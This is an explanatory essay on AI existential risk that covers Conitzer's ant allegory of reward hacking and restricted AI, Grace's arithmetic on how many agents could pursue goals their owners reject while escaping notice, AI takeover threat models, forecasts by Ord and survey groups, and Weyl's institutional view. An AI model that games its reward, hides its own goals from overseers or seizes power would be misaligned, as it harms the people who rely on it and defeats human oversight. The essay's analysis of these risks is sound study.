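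In the first memoir, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans have no idea what to do, because they have studied only bridges and anteaters.

The humans in the next memoir have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release the animals next to the colonies and spear them, usually in time to protect the ants. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. In most stories about reward hacking, the designers could have seen the problem coming, but ants couldn't understand an anteater farm even if someone explained it to them.

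Conitzer then imagines the ants restricting what humans may do. The restrictions prevent anteater farms, but they also prevent humans from curing a fungal disease that is killing the colonies. If humans may study the world but help only with familiar jobs, they can identify the fungus but must let it spread. If they may only give advice, as in some proposals for safe AI, they can tell ants where the food is but can't explain infectious disease. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from the others but can't develop a medicine.

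In a later memoir, the anthill is sacred, and the humans may do anything except alter it. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety, and the ants never leave Earth. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides to send some ants away at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the offer would hardly be ants.

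The restricted humans still do the ants no harm. The colonies die of a fungus that would have killed them anyway, so anyone whose main worry is that AI will destroy humanity might gladly accept the same arrangement with AI. Conitzer allows for this reaction, but thinks people who have it should admit how much they would be giving up.

It also matters whether the gap between people and AI would be as wide as the gap between ants and people. Unlike ants, people have language and can spend years learning something difficult. If a superintelligence could explain its options to someone willing to study them, people could keep making the important choices. Conitzer is sceptical, and points out that after a century people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. But engineers use quantum physics to design electronics, so people can make good decisions about things they don't grasp intuitively.

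He accepts that many researchers are preparing for less extreme systems, such as an AI that surpasses people mainly in speed or engineering, and that their methods may work well for those. But he suspects that aligning a mind as far above us as we are above ants is "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require answers to all the main problems of philosophy. These include whether there are facts about right and wrong that such a mind could discover for itself.

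### Brains or culture?

The gorilla problem seems to rest on the idea that humans prevailed because each of them is cleverer than a gorilla, which Grace thinks is mostly wrong. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced most of Bob's power, but hardly any of that intelligence was his own. It came from the many people who lived between Alice's time and his and shared what they discovered. Bob also has banks, instant messages and the internet to help him work with others, whereas Alice had perhaps an occasional meeting of several tribes.

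History supports her view. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people had brains about as big as ours but little dominance over other species. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using technology. Human techne has improved enormously over historical time, even though human intelligence has changed little.

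Joseph Henrich, the anthropologist behind DeLong's idea of an anthology intelligence, cites an experiment that compared apes with two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantity and cause, but far better at copying a solution someone had shown them. A modest difference in the ability to learn from others can become a huge difference in power once knowledge has accumulated for a few thousand generations.

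Brains are still part of the explanation, since chimpanzees have had just as long to build a civilisation and haven't. But we then need to ask how well an AI can absorb what others know and add to it, as well as how clever it is alone. Grace would not expect an AI with human-level intelligence and nothing else to do much better than a genius in the Stone Age. She argues that such intelligence achieves almost nothing by itself, since people needed millions of lifetimes to invent rope.

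Jebari and Lundborg argue that people differ more in techne than in intelligence, so a machine that had overtaken the least capable people would still be far behind the most capable. They therefore expect a prolonged transition, during which human organisations could control AI. But AI could cross even a wide gap quickly if progress is fast, and by METR's measurements the length of task that AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year.

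### One mind against a hundred thousand

Grace's main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest mathematicians of the century, worked on it. She thinks a few key people may, at most, have halved the labour it needed.

If the project took three years, it used about 300,000 years of human work. A machine that did the work of ten people would need 30,000 years to do the same. Grace says that anyone who expects a mind slightly above the human level to invent better weapons than a whole society can is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

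She makes the same point about everyday technology. Someone twice as clever as everybody else doesn't get a phone twice as good. They may earn more and buy more phones, but only the same phones anyone else can buy, because one person adds almost nothing to what society already knows.

The atomic bomb required less thinking than the number of people on the project suggests, since most of them built and ran enormous factories. A machine could have replaced the scientists and engineers by doing the work of a few thousand people, but it would still have needed workers to build the factories.

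Grace's arithmetic applies to a single mind, but AI could consist of many. Ten thousand copies of a machine would match the Manhattan Project's workforce if each did the work of ten people. Coordination would take some of their time, as in any large group, but one commenter on Grace's essay expected AI systems to coordinate better with each other than with people, because people would be too slow.

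AI also would not have to build a culture from nothing. Russell expects every general-purpose system to have access to all of humanity's knowledge and skills, and today's systems have already learned from a large part of what people have written. Grace notes that people also learn by copying habits, working alongside others, and inheriting things such as factories, which embody knowledge that nobody may have written down. Her best guess is still that AI will be better than people at both extracting stored knowledge and coordinating. She accepts that this may leave AI in a stronger position than the simple argument about individual intelligence suggests.

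### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

In 2026, large teams of AI systems began to solve famous problems. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars in 2000. The solution shows that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when a smooth force drives the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

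That is 880,000 hours of work by agents, or about 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a mathematician's, so this total doesn't measure how much human work the agents replaced. But it shows how Grace's arithmetic can fail to apply to AI. The agents did centuries of work in less than four days, which no human organisation could have done on a problem that only specialists understand.

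On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

A footnote in Grace's essay fits these cases better than the Manhattan Project does. Suppose we could grade mathematical problems by difficulty, and several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10. Then society can't solve a level 10 problem either, however many people work on it. The first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best human mathematician, but it would already have surpassed the whole of humanity. The factor of a hundred thousand doesn't apply here, because extra people help only with work they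 can divide.

Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it. By the standard of Grace's footnote, the two together had surpassed both the best individual and society. The proof was not purely an AI's work, because Alpöge guided the approach at first, though he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

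The Navier–Stokes result may also depend on human work, although how much is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished research with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that research. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, written with much help from AI, that the equations can blow up without any outside force.

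The footnote also treats a problem as if it were solved in one step, but mathematicians often work in stages. Each generation proves results that make the rest of the problem easier, so a problem at level 10 in 1859 may have been at a lower level by 2026. AI started from what human mathematicians had already proved. It surpassed what society had achieved so far, but we can't know whether people would have reached the same result without it in another fifty years.

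Unlike Conitzer's ants, people can trust an answer that they haven't followed, as long as they can state exactly what would count as a correct one. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading the proof at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. But the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematicians can state exactly what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can do the same for a good economic policy or a safe successor to today's AI.

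### Ordinary work is harder to check

AI does less well where people have no such test. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and had people grade the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent.

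On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This last weakness would matter a great deal in a society of AI systems, because cumulative culture depends on keeping good ideas and dropping bad ones. Ten thousand agents that each overrated their own work might pass on their mistakes along with their discoveries. In mathematics, a proof checker can catch the mistakes, which may be why AI teams have had some of their most striking successes there.

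Epoch's finding is based on one organisation's tasks and its own idea of good work. The average of 82 per cent is fairly close to the standard, and two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The results show that a model can contribute to a famous proof and still be an unsatisfactory colleague, but they don't suggest that this will last long.

### Money, allies and legal standing

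Someone can be good at solving hard problems without having power over other people. Grace points out that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. By the estimates she cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. Money, friends, a good reputation and a position that makes others listen help people gain power, and AI systems may have few of these.

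Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet, that people are too alike for us to learn much from such comparisons, would apply here too. Grace disagrees, and uses chess to show how widely human ability varies. The best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, and an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. But even the cleverest person has only one body and 24 hours in a day, and Mensa members might have more influence if each could make ten thousand copies of themselves.

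Law and ownership are a more serious obstacle. Early humans could take land from mammoths without dealing with courts, police or banks. But people already own nearly everything an AI would need, including the computers it runs on. If an AI does valuable work, the payment goes to its owner. It can't vote or hold property in its own name, and Grace thinks people may refuse to give AI systems these rights.

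She also expects AI systems to add to humanity's shared knowledge. A household normally sells its labour and buys what it needs, and would gain little by trying to develop a private technology. An AI slightly more capable than people would be in the same position. If so, its discoveries would make everyone more capable, and it would gain no special advantage from them.

People may well give up some of this protection for convenience. Many already let AI agents send messages and spend money for them. Grace imagines persuasive AI systems with no property or votes, and thinks there would be a constant risk of people willingly handing them power. An AI without legal rights could also gain influence if the company that owned it relied on its advice.

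How much power AI systems could take also depends on how much of their work they could direct towards their own goals. Grace calls this an empirical question that the basic argument for AI risk leaves out. If all the world's AI systems together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't seize control, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

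The effort that AI agents put into goals their owners would reject is roughly equal to that of n × s × f people, where n is the number of agents, s is the number of people whose work each agent can do, and f is the share of the agents' effort that goes to those goals. Ten million agents that each did the work of ten people and spent one-thousandth of their effort on such goals would match 10,000,000 × 10 × 0.001 = 100,000 people, which is roughly the size of the Manhattan Project's workforce. To work as a single project, however, the agents would have to share the same goals, find one another and escape notice.

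Grace thinks this effort could be tiny at first, because AI might do only a small part of the world's thinking and spend most of it on the tasks people assign. In one future she describes, AI takes several decades to account for most of the world's thinking, and people get plenty of experience dealing with its attempts to gain power. They would have much less time to learn if n and s grew as quickly as AI's abilities have in the past two years.

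## Is humanity or AI the greater existential risk?

Humans had the power to destroy their own future before anyone built advanced AI. A useful baseline for comparing the two dangers is the risk people would face if they had invented neither nuclear weapons nor AI.

### The risk from nature

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to estimate a limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were a constant 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that. Applying the same one-in-ten threshold to the genus *Homo*, which originated about two million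 years ago, gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century.

This method also covers dangers that nobody has thought of, since our ancestors survived those too. But survivors' records can make the past look safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their past. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached that stage would mostly have reached it early and would have short records. So a record as long as our 200,000 years would still be surprising. Correcting for this effect changes the limit by less than a factor of two when the stage depends on a single chance event.

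The correction would be much larger if the stage always took close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

The limit applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports the objection that modern civilisation has weaknesses that early humans didn't, such as cities that depend on distant supplies of food and power. A government might also mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. But people would then be adding most of the danger. Natural disease would have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious limit allows.

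### Why most of the estimated risk is human-made

No such limit exists for nuclear weapons, because they are only 81 years old. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rough calculation instead. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the researchers' most cautious limit on natural risk and 290 times their tightest.

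The "one in a thousand" is an assumption, and extinction is harder to cause than it sounds. One team of climate modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked sunlight. Another team expects much less smoke. Even the worse outcome would leave billions alive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. They also know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could cause extinction.

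Researchers attribute most of the risk to technologies that are new or don't yet exist, because they have good evidence that natural risk is low but no long record that would rule out a high risk from engineered diseases or AI. The lack of a record allows for high estimates but isn't evidence for them, so other arguments have to justify them.

### Ord's table

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord studied each danger in turn and judged how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe within a century, counting collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The table takes his figures from a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. A few that the review leaves out come from McAleese (2022), *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, and a forum post by MichaelA, *Some thoughts on Toby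 Ord's existential risk estimates*.

| Cause | Chance within 100 years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
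| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.02% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 0.2% |

Each yearly figure is the constant annual risk that would produce a total risk of R over T years, calculated as 1 − (1 − R)^(1/T). For AI, a 10 per cent risk over 100 years gives 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.1 per cent a year. This average can mislead, because the danger from AI would probably be low until someone built a system capable of taking over, and then rise sharply.

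Unaligned AI is the largest risk in the table, at 10 per cent, but the other human-made risks add up to about 9 per cent. Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and a much smaller error would put their total above AI's. Over half of the 9 per cent comes from the "other" and "unforeseen" categories, which are the hardest to check.

Ord reconsidered four of the risks in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were no longer on the worst path and scientists had largely ruled out the most extreme warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that provided about 45 per cent of funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. One reason he had not rated nuclear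 risk higher in his book was that he knew of no way for the existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

He saw some changes in AI that raised the risk and others that lowered it. Companies were racing each other harder, but the leading systems were now language models, which had been trained on a vast amount of text about human values and didn't pursue goals unless someone built them into agents. This last difference is less reassuring in 2026, because companies have since built agents out of language models and sold them widely.

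### A tournament for forecasters

One person's judgement may be unusual, so researchers have also asked groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants included 80 experts on particular risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and could win money for persuading others.

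The median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median superforecaster gave 2 per cent. Few people changed their minds, and some participants later said the written comments were too slow and too hard to follow for a proper argument.

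The superforecasters' answers also depend heavily on the question. These are their median estimates for the period up to 2100, where extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.07% |
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

Nuclear war is about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI is about five times as likely to kill everyone. Online forecasters whose answers appear in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2023) ranked AI first on both questions, but saw an even stronger contrast between the two dangers. They gave a catastrophe caused by AI a 55 per cent chance of killing nearly everyone, compared with 2 per cent for a nuclear war. The gap makes sense if they were imagining an AI that had taken control. A nuclear war would end when the weapons ran out or the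 governments collapsed, whereas such an AI could keep killing people until nobody was left to oppose it.

Even given the same forecasts, which risk is worse depends on what someone values. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should give great weight to nuclear war, while someone concerned mainly with whether humanity has a future has more reason to focus on AI.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

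More recent surveys mostly ask about AI alone. In late 2025, researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. The experts thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that five kinds, including cyberattacks and the concentration of power, stayed above 10 per cent even with practical countermeasures.

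These figures are much less alarming than they look, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about what Hurricane Katrina cost, counted as a catastrophe. They are good evidence of how much trouble experts expect from AI, but very weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

The most useful recent comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted that May and June. It asked about more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, from AI and from any cause, in two scenarios. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work in the rapid one.

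In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent from AI and 15 per cent from any cause. In the slow scenario, the chance from AI was 2 per cent. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30 per cent in the slow one, so AI is a greater danger than all other causes combined only in the rapid scenario. By late 2026, AI had gone well beyond the slow scenario in mathematics and programming, so the higher figures seem more relevant, although machines that outdo people at all physical work are still some way off.

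The experts who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without AI was hard to imagine. Others saw nuclear war and pandemics as large risks in their own right. The two groups may therefore have disagreed more about which disasters to count as AI risks than about what would happen.

### Who counts as the cause?

People build AI, sell it and decide what to connect it to, so a catastrophe caused by AI is also one caused by humans. Ord's 10 per cent for "unaligned AI" already has this problem. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five things it might include:

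- an AI that doesn't try to do what its operators want
- one that tries but makes a disastrous mistake
- one that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator
- one that gives people what they think they value rather than what they really do
- one that has no goals but upsets a delicate situation, such as the nuclear balance

Ord's book concentrates on the first but also mentions misuse, and the post's author couldn't tell whether the 10 per cent covered it.

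*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the ways a disaster could start into misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes companies to release systems too early. It gives no probability for any of these, but argues that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain each step, including why nobody intervened and why no survivors recovered. Different safeguards work at different steps, so it helps to ask who intends the harm and who could stop it.

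| Case | Who intends the harm? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | National leaders, or nobody if it starts with a false alarm | Leaders, and officers who refuse or delay |
| Pandemic made with AI help | A person, a group or a state | AI developers, laboratories and DNA suppliers beforehand, and health services afterwards |
| Takeover by people using AI | The people taking over | Their staff, rival governments, and developers who limit what the AI will do |
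| Takeover by AI | No person, though the AI's goals may lead to it | Developers and governments beforehand, and perhaps nobody afterwards |

If responsibility requires intention, people are responsible for the second and third cases, usually for the first, and never for the fourth. They are responsible for all four if failing to prevent a disaster they could have prevented also counts.

Re-sorting Ord's figures shows how much this matters. The table below adds up the risks without adjusting for overlap. We invented the shares in the second and third rows because nobody knows the real ones.

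| What counts as an AI risk? | AI | Other human causes |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's own category | 10% | 9% |
| Only harm that no person intends, if a quarter of Ord's AI risk is deliberate misuse | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| Any disaster that AI contributes to, if it contributes to half of all engineered pandemics | 11.7% | 7.3% |
| Nothing, because people build the AI | 0% | 19% |

The order changes twice although the total risk stays the same. Moving just over half a percentage point from AI to deliberate misuse would put other human causes ahead of AI. In all four rows, human-made risk is far greater than natural risk.

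Sorting existential risks by what would prevent them is the most useful way to decide what to do. A reliable method of giving AI the goals its makers intend would greatly help prevent a takeover by AI. It would not help prevent a nuclear war that started without AI, and it might make a takeover by people easier, because their AI would obey them.

### When AI does what its owner wants

Grace and Young call this last danger human non-alignment. People who agree about most things today might want very different futures if they had far more power. In their example, a utilitarian (who wants as much happiness as possible), a deep ecologist (who values nature for its own sake), and a Christian might all support a law against polluting rivers. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might cover the planet with computers running happy minds, and the ecologist might return it to wilderness. Each would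 see the other's future as a terrible loss. If AI lets some people bring about the future they prefer, the result could be a catastrophe by almost everyone else's standards, even though the AI worked perfectly.

One reply is that people's values may turn out to be fairly similar after enough thought. Grace and Young also list a more troublesome objection, that the argument applies to anything that empowers humans. Farming, printing and electricity all gave people more power to pursue their own ideas of a good future, so by this reasoning each was an existential risk. The argument doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous among useful technologies.

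The objection is correct about the argument as Grace and Young state it. A supporter has to add that AI would increase power much more than earlier technologies did, or distribute it much less evenly. Both claims are plausible. Rulers have so far needed many people to cooperate with them, and AI could replace those people. But if many groups had AI of similar quality, each would still have to compromise with the others, and the utilitarian and the ecologist would be in roughly the same position as they are now.

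Forecasters take a milder form of this danger seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought that if AI advanced rapidly, there was about a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Countries have recovered from dictatorship before, so this would be a permanent loss of humanity's future only if the new rulers could never lose power.

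### One more finger on the trigger

AI can also help people who only want to destroy. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, concludes that superintelligence is therefore the wrong thing to worry about. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he points out that a mind can't hurt anyone unless it is connected to something dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal or a biology laboratory. Stalin was not a superintelligence, but he controlled the Soviet security services and killed about a million people in two years. People already control the dangerous equipment, so a hostile superintelligence would add only one more mind that could misuse it.

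Sotos calculates that if N people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a small chance P of doing so in any year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 0.69/(N × P) years. If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to make a sufficiently deadly microbe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using that knowledge in a given year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting 231 years. Adding one more such mind, human or artificial, shortens this by only 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the figure is 23 years, and one more mind shortens it by less than seven hours.

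The result depends on assuming that a superintelligence has the same tiny chance of ending civilisation each year as one biologist. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5 per cent chance, and notes that it would be as dangerous as 50,000 biologists. He thinks a world with that many capable biologists is more likely than such a machine and will come sooner. But by his own formula, adding the machine to a world with 3,000 biologists would make a real difference, because the time civilisation has an even chance of surviving would fall from 231 years to about 13.

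His second argument is that risk can't exceed 100 per cent, so if humans already have a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a hostile machine can add at most one percentage point. But the same reasoning works in reverse. If we first counted a machine with a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the biologists could add at most one percentage point. The argument makes whichever cause we count second look minor, even when that cause would be enough on its own.

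Sotos is more persuasive about what to do. Laboratories that refuse to make dangerous DNA, and weapons that nobody can launch without authorisation, protect people against terrorists, foolish leaders and hostile AI. These safeguards would also delay a superintelligence that needed large amounts of some physical material. But they protect only against dangers people have foreseen, and a superintelligence might invent new ones.

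### Could AI lower the other risks?

AI may also protect people. Ord gives the example of machines that read all the genetic material in samples such as waste water, which could reveal a new disease before anyone has symptoms. AI could help to interpret the results and design vaccines. It has already predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, whereas biologists had previously worked out about 50,000. But faster biological research also helps people who want to make a disease, and they need to succeed only once against defenders who have to protect everyone.

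In a stronger version of the argument, McAleese reasons that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to end every other existential risk, which would make delaying it dangerous too. He uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as people remain vulnerable, and step risks, which come with a single event. Asteroids are a state risk, because every extra year brings another chance of a collision. The arrival of superintelligence is a step risk, because the danger stops growing once the transition is over.

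We can work out when taking the step would lower the total. Let a be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, o the risk from everything else over the same period, and e the share of that other risk that an aligned superintelligence would remove. Without superintelligence the total risk is o. With it, the total is a + (1 − a)(1 − e)o. Building it lowers the risk only if

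a/(1 − a) < e × o/(1 − o)

On Ord's figures, o is about 9 per cent for the next century. If an aligned superintelligence would remove all of that risk (e = 1), building it is worthwhile only if a is below 9 per cent. If it would remove half, a must be below about 4.7 per cent. Ord's estimate for AI is 10 per cent, which allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence this century, so the risk if somebody does must be higher. On his figures, AI would therefore increase the total risk over the next hundred years. Over 500 years at the same rate, o would reach 38 per cent, so even a fairly dangerous superintelligence might eventually be worth building.

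Another question is when to build a superintelligence. McAleese guessed in 2022 that one built then would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. The other existential risks, as Ord estimates them, add only about 0.09 points per year. On these estimates, waiting a year would remove about ten times as much risk as it added.

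McAleese's two guesses could easily be wrong, but the conclusion holds even if they are off by a fairly large amount. Waiting stops being worthwhile only if a year of research lowers the risk by less than about 0.09 points. This could happen if researchers ran out of useful ideas, or if companies spent the extra time racing each other. The other risks may also change. Delay could become much more dangerous if cheap tools for creating diseases quickly became widespread.

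Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would lower other risks only if its owners wanted it to. A government that had one might use it to disarm its rivals and keep its own weapons. The experts in the 2026 survey also don't seem to expect AI to give much protection from other risks this century. Their answers imply a risk of about 5 per cent from causes other than AI, whether AI advances slowly or rapidly. If they thought rapid progress would make the world much safer in other ways, that figure should have been clearly lower in the rapid scenario. These estimates are rough, though, because they come from subtracting one median from another, and the survey didn't ask directly about AI's benefits.

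### How far to trust the numbers

The percentages in this debate express how confident people are. An insurer can estimate a house's chance of burning down this year from how often thousands of other houses have burned down, but nobody has seen thousands of civilisations build superintelligence. Two well-informed people can therefore give very different percentages without either miscalculating.

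The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that 7 of 163 forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, which would mean that no evidence could change their minds.

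Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When researchers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. People asked for a percentage may pick a small whole number because those are the percentages they are used to. A member of the institute's staff expected this to affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament didn't test whether it did.

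The choice of experts also affects the result. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. But concern about AI extends beyond that movement. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad.

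Past accuracy hasn't settled which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It also isn't clear that someone who forecasts the next three years well will do the same for the next 75.

More information about today's AI may not resolve the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about existential risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments in hundreds of podcast interviews into their premises. The two sides disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, but rarely about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, expects defences to keep up with each new danger, as they have with spam. Roman Yampolskiy,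 a computer scientist who works on AI safety, answers that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe.

The estimates are still good enough for comparing human risks with natural ones. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that someone very sceptical of such guesses might put the total risk this century at 1 in 1,000 instead of Ord's 1 in 6. Even that is ten times his figure for natural risks, so humans would still be a greater danger to themselves than nature is. Whether AI is more dangerous than everything else people do is a much closer question, and errors of this size could easily reverse the answer.

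Which risk is greater matters less for many decisions than it might seem. A 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies amounts to about eight million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. Whether to spend the next million dollars on nuclear safety or AI safety depends on how much the money would reduce each risk, and the larger risk is not always cheaper to reduce.

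## Can AI be governed the way institutions are?

Societies have centuries of practice at controlling organisations that can do far more than any one person. If AI is the same sort of system, some of the methods used to control organisations should work on it too. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, goes further and argues that people should stop treating AI as a separate mind.

### Weyl's superintelligence

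Weyl believes superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. The abstract of his Harvard talk, the Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025), lists religions, corporations, markets and democracies as the real superintelligences. He sees AI as a new way of mapping and extending relationships among people, so he wants engineers to build it into these systems rather than build a rival to them.

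Weyl's idea of intelligence differs from Bostrom's, which is about performance. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl cares less about whether a system completes a task as a human would than about whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to what it finds. His model is the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's idea that living things and their surroundings regulate themselves as one system.

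Weyl argues that engineers who separate digital systems from people make those systems dangerous and less useful, because they cut off feedback. Systems need feedback for homeostasis, the ability to keep themselves stable, as a body does when it sweats in hot weather. If a factory makes faulty brakes, for example, its managers hear about it from mechanics, customers and the lawyers of people who crashed. He contrasts this separation with Kaizen, a method Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave line workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, and the workers used it to improve their own steps.

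But feedback keeps a system close to its target, whatever the target is. A thermostat set to 50 degrees will keep a house at 50 degrees, and a more accurate thermostat will only make the people inside more uncomfortable. Social media companies get feedback from billions of people through clicks, yet Weyl himself blames social media for making polarisation worse. Tobacco companies had people working at every level and still sold cigarettes. Keeping people involved helps only if they can change the system's target.

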